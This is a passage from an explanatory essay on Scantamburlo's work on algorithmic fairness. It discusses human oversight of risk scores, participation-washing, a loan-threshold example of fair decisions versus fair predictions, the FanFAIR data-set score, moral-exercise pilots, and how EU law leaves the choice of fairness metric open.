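A defender of Aristotle could reply that a judge who is harsher on Black defendants lacks the virtue of equity. That is true by definition, but courts have to rely on their existing judges, some of whom may lack it. Scantamburlo recommends ethical training for AI developers but says little about the officials who use AI.

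The evidence counts less against Scantamburlo's case for deliberation. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a specific prediction, whereas people can debate metrics and acceptable errors before anyone uses the system. Green's own proposal requires this kind of debate. A government agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. Green's evidence does not show that public bodies would judge better than individual officials, but public bodies would at least have to give reasons that others could challenge.

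### Why fairness has no final fix

Scantamburlo's third question is about technological solutionism, Evgeny Morozov's name for the belief that the right technology can solve complex social problems. Researchers and companies have produced many tools for measuring and improving fairness. Scantamburlo worries that these encourage people to treat fairness as a separate feature that developers can add to a system. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had already listed solutionism among five "traps" for designers:

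- Framing: they model the algorithm but leave out part of the system around it, such as the judge who reads the score.
- Portability: they reuse a tool in a setting that it does not suit.
- Formalism: they expect a formula to express the full meaning of fairness.
- Ripple effect: they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- Solutionism: they do not consider that the best solution may involve no technology.

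Experiments that Green cites illustrate the ripple effect. Judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the scores would not have noticed this change.

Fazelpour and Lipton make a related criticism of the usual technical remedies, which change the data, the learning algorithm or the decision thresholds. They want people to ask first what caused a disparity and who is responsible for changing it. For example, if women have less experience because earlier employers turned them away, adjusting one firm's classifier does not change those employers' practices.

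Fairness also depends on other values. Scantamburlo points out that elections cannot be fair without freedom of speech and open communication. The fairness of automated decisions depends partly on transparency. Articles 12–14 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and explain its purpose, logic and likely consequences. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A loan applicant who does not know that a program made the decision is unlikely to use this right.

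In practice, the right may not help much. Green notes that an organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each automated decision. European regulators say that rubber-stamping does not count and that human involvement must be "meaningful", but none of the policies that Green examined defines the word. The applicant also has to request a review, and can do so only after the harm has occurred. Even then, the reviewer may do no better than the program.

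Scantamburlo concludes that fairness is what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called a wicked problem in 1973. Such a problem can never be completely formulated or conclusively solved. People stop working on it because they run out of time or money, and each attempt at a solution raises new problems. For example, Bakalar and colleagues cite research showing that, in certain situations, if a lender equalised false negative rates between racial groups, more African American borrowers would get loans, but some would be unable to repay and their credit scores would predictably fall.

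Still, people may be able to fix parts of a problem that nobody can solve completely. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that IBM's program for classifying gender from photographs performed poorly on dark-skinned women. IBM trained a new system on more representative data and reportedly reduced its error rates for these women almost tenfold. Researchers later raised ethical objections to the task itself, even when a program does it accurately. But if someone is going to use such a program, the lower error rate matters a great deal.

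### Is listening more important than the outcome?

Because every solution is incomplete, Scantamburlo proposes focusing on the process of looking for one. She claims that trying to hear what stakeholders and minority representatives need is "even more important than the resulting outcome".

A weaker version of this idea was already familiar. Selbst and colleagues had advised designers to think in terms of "process rather than solutions". Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, also describe fairness as a process that is never fully "solved". They separate how a system should balance people's interests from whether it does so in practice, and they keep measuring the results. They value a good process largely because it lets a company notice and correct its mistakes.

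The people a system affects are worth listening to because they may know about harms that developers have not thought to measure. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists several reasons for involving them, including learning from their expertise and giving decision-making power to people who have less of it. Scantamburlo says that involving them also creates the culture and attitudes a field needs to keep making progress. An organisation used to listening may also discover sooner that its last solution was wrong.

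However, these reasons do not show that listening matters more than the outcome. Someone who would have repaid a loan but was refused it still doesn't have the money, however many people the bank consulted. This person has the kind of non-comparative complaint that Scantamburlo says the metrics miss. Some of the reasons for listening also depend on outcomes, since discovering a harm is useful mainly because someone can then prevent it. If a bank consulted people for years and its decisions became no fairer, that would be evidence against its process.

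The claim also gives organisations an easy excuse. Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn against "participation-washing" and distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people contribute labour or data, sometimes without consent or pay. In participation as consultation, developers ask for people's views, perhaps in a single focus group. Participation as justice requires a long-term relationship in which communities help decide whether and how to build a system. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that it is unclear what meaningful participation involves and that organisations may co-opt it. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) repeats the warning about companies and asks how the people who organise participation should deal with unequal power.

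Gathering and listening to people's needs, as Scantamburlo describes it, could be no more than consultation. A bank could hear every objection to its lending program and still use it unchanged. Under Green's proposal for government agencies, by contrast, the public could refuse to approve an algorithm, so the people consulted would have some control over the outcome.

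## How has the article been received and carried further?

Few researchers have cited the article so far. In July 2026, its page in Ca' Foscari's repository listed 13 citations in the publication database Scopus and 7 in Web of Science. The University of Trieste's page for it had listed 13 and 6 in January. Three of the citing works, two of them co-written by Scantamburlo, mention the article in no more than a sentence each. None of the three disputes its argument or examines its use of Laudan.

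### What it is cited for

Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, cite the article only in their introduction, for the aim of combining useful metrics with conceptual questions. But their own subject is a good example of what the article describes. They examine Cleanlab, a program that looks for wrong labels in data sets. If a classifier gives a photograph labelled "male" a higher probability of being female than it gives, on average, to photographs labelled "female", Cleanlab treats the "male" label as a probable error.

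This method assumes that everyone has exactly one correct label and that the data set includes that label. If the only labels are "male" and "female", a non-binary person has no correct label. For some transgender people, a label that was correct when the data was collected may be wrong later. Quaresmini and Primiero propose adding missing labels and estimating the probability that a label has changed. This turns a conceptual objection into a new technical problem, but does not settle whether anyone should infer gender from faces. They oppose the practice, but want to make it fairer because companies already sell it.

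In *FanFAIR*, Gallese, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2025) cite the article for the idea that fairness can mean judging flexibly where a rule is too general. For example, it might be fair not to use an accurate diagnostic model on a patient whose characteristics are rare in the training data.

The rest of that paper takes nearly the opposite approach. FanFAIR is a program that gives a data set a single fairness score. It calculates how balanced the outcomes are, how many records and outliers there are, and how much data is missing, while users rate quality and legal and ethical compliance themselves. A well-known breast cancer data set scored 70%. The researchers had set its quality at 70% themselves and, finding no information about consent, assumed that the hospital had dealt with it properly. A set of voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease scored 65%. It scored well on size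 because it has 195 recordings, but the program could not detect that they came from only 31 people.

FanFAIR does not yet check whether groups such as women and men are equally represented. A data set drawn entirely from men could therefore score well, unless a user marked it down for breaking the principle of non-discrimination. Gallese and colleagues stress that the scores cannot replace human choices, and they quote David Robinson's warning that quantification can act as "a moral anesthetic". The separate ratings may help someone improve a data set. But the overall score raises the same question that Scantamburlo asked about fairness metrics in 2021, because users can learn very little from "70% fair" about whom the data might harm.

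### Fair predictions or fair decisions?

Scantamburlo's most substantial continuation of the article is *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023), written with Baumann and Heitz, two researchers in Zurich. They cite the 2021 article once, for the move from solutions to processes. They argue that a prediction model by itself is neither fair nor unfair, because it affects people only when someone uses it to make a decision. The final version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2024.

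The 2021 article defined its metrics in terms of the prediction Ŷ, as if a positive prediction were already a job offer. The later paper revises this by defining them in terms of the decision D, which can depend on more than the prediction.

A loan shows the difference. Suppose a bank gains α if a borrower repays and loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. If the probability of repayment is p, the bank should lend when its expected profit from the loan is greater than γ:

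pα − (1 − p)β > γ

Collecting the terms in p gives p(α + β) > β + γ, so the bank should lend if

p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

With α = 100, β = 900 and γ = 20, the threshold is 920/1,000, or 0.92. If the bank raises its interest rate so that α = 200, the threshold falls to 920/1,100, or about 0.84 (assuming the higher rate does not cause more defaults). An applicant with an 88% chance of repaying would therefore get the loan only at the higher rate.

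A classifier tuned for accuracy would be of little use to this bank because it would predict repayment for anyone more than 50% likely to repay. At the original interest rate, a loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses 300 on average. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that model builders should normally supply probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

The bank's threshold also affects group fairness. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the model estimates their chances of repaying correctly:

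| Probability of repayment | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 50 |
| 88% | 10 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.92, the bank lends to 50 people in each group, which satisfies statistical parity. At 0.84, it lends to 60 in the first group and 90 in the second. Among people who would repay, members of the first group are slightly more likely to get a loan at the old threshold (59% against 54%) and much less likely at the new one (70% against 93%). Although the model is the same in both cases, an auditor who approved it before the bank changed its interest rate would need to check the decisions again.

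A bank that cares about fairness can look for the most profitable rule that satisfies a chosen metric. For statistical parity or equality of opportunity, this rule sets a separate threshold for each group. For predictive parity, it can mean refusing the safest applicants. Suppose the bank wants 80% of its borrowers in each group to repay, but 90% of all applicants in one group would do so. Lending to everyone in that group gives a rate of 90%, and lending only to the safest applicants gives an even higher one. The bank can reach 80% only by accepting the riskier applicants and refusing the safest. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz proved that the most profitable rule takes this form in such cases, though the people refused could reasonably object, since they are the most likely to repay.

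### Who needs to tell whom what

Scantamburlo and colleagues divide the work between two roles. The prediction-modeler, perhaps a software company or a bank's data science department, tries to predict accurately. The decision-maker, such as the bank's management, uses the predictions for some other purpose, such as profit. The decision-maker should choose which groups to consider, which metric to use and how much profit to give up, because the prediction-modeler usually knows too little about the setting. To do this, the two have to exchange at least the following information:

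| | From decision-maker to prediction-modeler | From prediction-modeler to decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | Target variable | Model, its performance, and a way to convert its scores into probabilities |
| With a fairness condition | Target variable and protected attribute | Model, its performance, a conversion for each group, and the spread of probabilities within each group |

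The last item would let the bank in the example foresee that a lower threshold would open a gap of 30 percentage points. If a supplier delivered only the model, the bank could not work this out.

The framework makes the 2021 article more practical by specifying who should answer some of the article's conceptual questions. It also narrows the article's proposal. Scantamburlo wanted citizens, judges and public bodies to deliberate about metrics, but loan applicants are not part of this exchange. The bank chooses the metric and decides how much fairness is worth to it, although it has a financial interest in the answer.

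The required information may also fail to reveal a badly chosen target. If a court asks for predictions of arrests, a software company can supply everything in the table without either side asking whether arrests are a fair measure of crime. Scantamburlo and colleagues say their list is a minimum and does not limit anyone's responsibility. Even so, the prediction-modeler would have to question the target, a job the framework gives to the decision-maker.

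The claim that predictions cannot be unfair is also open to dispute. Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, by contrast, treat fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of decisions. Some philosophers hold that people can wrong others simply by what they believe about them. Scantamburlo and colleagues leave that debate aside and treat an unjust belief as a decision rule in someone's mind. A photo service that labels a non-binary person "male" is a difficult case for them, because the label may be hurtful even if nobody uses it to grant or refuse anything. They could plausibly reply that the company decided to display the label, but this makes "decision" a very broad term.

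### Moral exercises

In her 2021 article, Scantamburlo argued that people who work with AI need moral skills and practical wisdom. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) tested "moral exercises" for practising them, based partly on how early monastic communities made decisions together.

Participants read about an AI system, write down its possible risks and choose the one that worries them most. They then write down recommendations and choose one. Sitting in a circle, they read their choices aloud without explaining them, while the others write down what they hear as faithfully as they can. Each person then picks someone else's recommendation. Finally, small groups select two recommendations with wide support and write a third, which can combine several ideas or include an unusual one. The moderators count how often the groups' proposals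 overlap and rank them.

Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilot studies between June and December 2024, with 48 participants in total:

| Setting | Participants | Length | AI system discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services company in Milan | 13 employees | 4 hours | Assistant for searching the company's documents |
| AI ethics workshop in Germany | 20 researchers and professionals | 90 minutes | Tutor at a fictional university |
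| University course in Germany | 15 students | 90 minutes | Chatbot for study advice and emotional support |

The employees discussed a tool their company was already testing. They worried that it would return outdated information and that colleagues would talk to each other less, and they largely agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor its quality. The company used a report on the exercise when developing the tool. In a questionnaire, the employees rated the exercise on average 4.8 out of 5 for comfort and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection.

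The workshop participants took detailed notes but often used stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that a fictional case engaged them less than a real tool had engaged the employees. At the university, one student would have put sustainability first when working alone, but the group concentrated on shared concerns such as privacy. The student may have learned something from the others, or the group may have lost a good point. Some workshop participants had already feared that the final result would overlook marginal views.

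Reading aloud in turn gave everyone a chance to contribute, but it did not remove differences in power. Some employees thought it put people on an equal footing, while others were uneasy about speaking in front of their superiors. One suggested making the answers anonymous.

These pilots show that a company can fit such an exercise into half a day and get recommendations it is willing to use, but not that participants became better at judging AI systems. The researchers moderated the sessions and analysed the results themselves, and only the employees filled in a questionnaire. Nobody measured participants' judgement before and after the exercise or compared it with an ordinary meeting. The two shorter sessions also left out the final step, although according to the paper's discussion that step helped those groups see where they agreed and disagreed.

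Green's evidence on human oversight suggests a better test. Researchers could give the same algorithmic recommendations, some of them wrong, to people who had done the exercises and people who had not, and compare how many errors each group caught. Crafa and Scantamburlo accept that the effect on participants is hard to measure and suggest looking to psychology and education for methods.

### Related arguments in philosophy

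Fazelpour and Lipton criticise much the same research as Scantamburlo, but start from political philosophy. They compare it to ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society and judges real ones by how far they fall short. Researchers reason this way when they assume that a just world would have equal selection rates and then try to remove any difference. In an unjust world, this can be the wrong remedy, for example if it means hiring people for their long hair.

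Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism gives more guidance than Scantamburlo's, because it starts from the causes of a disparity and the likely effects of an intervention. Scantamburlo's covers more kinds of problems, including ambiguous terms and mismatches between formulas and legal doctrines, which are conceptual problems even if everyone agrees on what a just society would be like. Scantamburlo also treats such problems as part of assessing the research field, whereas Fazelpour and Lipton are mainly concerned with whether the field's interventions make society more just.

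In the doctoral thesis *Bias and Miscomputation* (University of Milan), Manganini (2025) does not cite the article but also denies that anyone can settle fairness in advance. Manganini argues that researchers tend to treat unfairness as a design error that better data would have prevented. Software engineers have recognised since the 1970s that large programs get worse unless people maintain them, and Manganini applies this idea to fairness, describing it as a set of repair practices. The people who make these repairs include poorly paid workers who label data, radiologists who check a program's results and ordinary users who report mistakes. Scantamburlo pays more attention to the people who debate and choose metrics, while Manganini adds those who deal with the errors afterwards and may know things about a system that its designers do not.

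### Who chooses the metric in practice?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires some AI developers to test data sets for bias, but Gallese and colleagues point out that it does not define "bias" or "fairness". According to Grazioso and colleagues, this leaves the choice of metrics to AI providers, standards bodies and ultimately the interpretation of non-discrimination law. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the duties for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027.

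Courts may therefore have the final say. In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The bank's threshold of 0.84 looks neutral, but under it 60% of one group and 90% of the other get loans. If these were ethnic groups, a court might presume discrimination from this gap, and the bank would have to prove otherwise. The court would still have to consider whether the disadvantage was "particular" and whether the bank's reasons justified it. A lack of statistical parity can thus be evidence of discrimination, even though the law does not define discrimination that way.

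An applicant also needs enough information to bring a complaint. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation must enable them to contest the decision. But a claim of indirect discrimination depends on comparing how the bank treated each group, and an explanation of one refusal may not reveal that.

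The Act's approach fits poorly with the division of work that Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz recommend. The provider of an AI system is often a software company. In their framework, that company is the prediction-modeler and should not choose the metric. If the provider has tested a credit model only for equal error rates, a bank that buys it may never ask whether that was the right test for its own loans.
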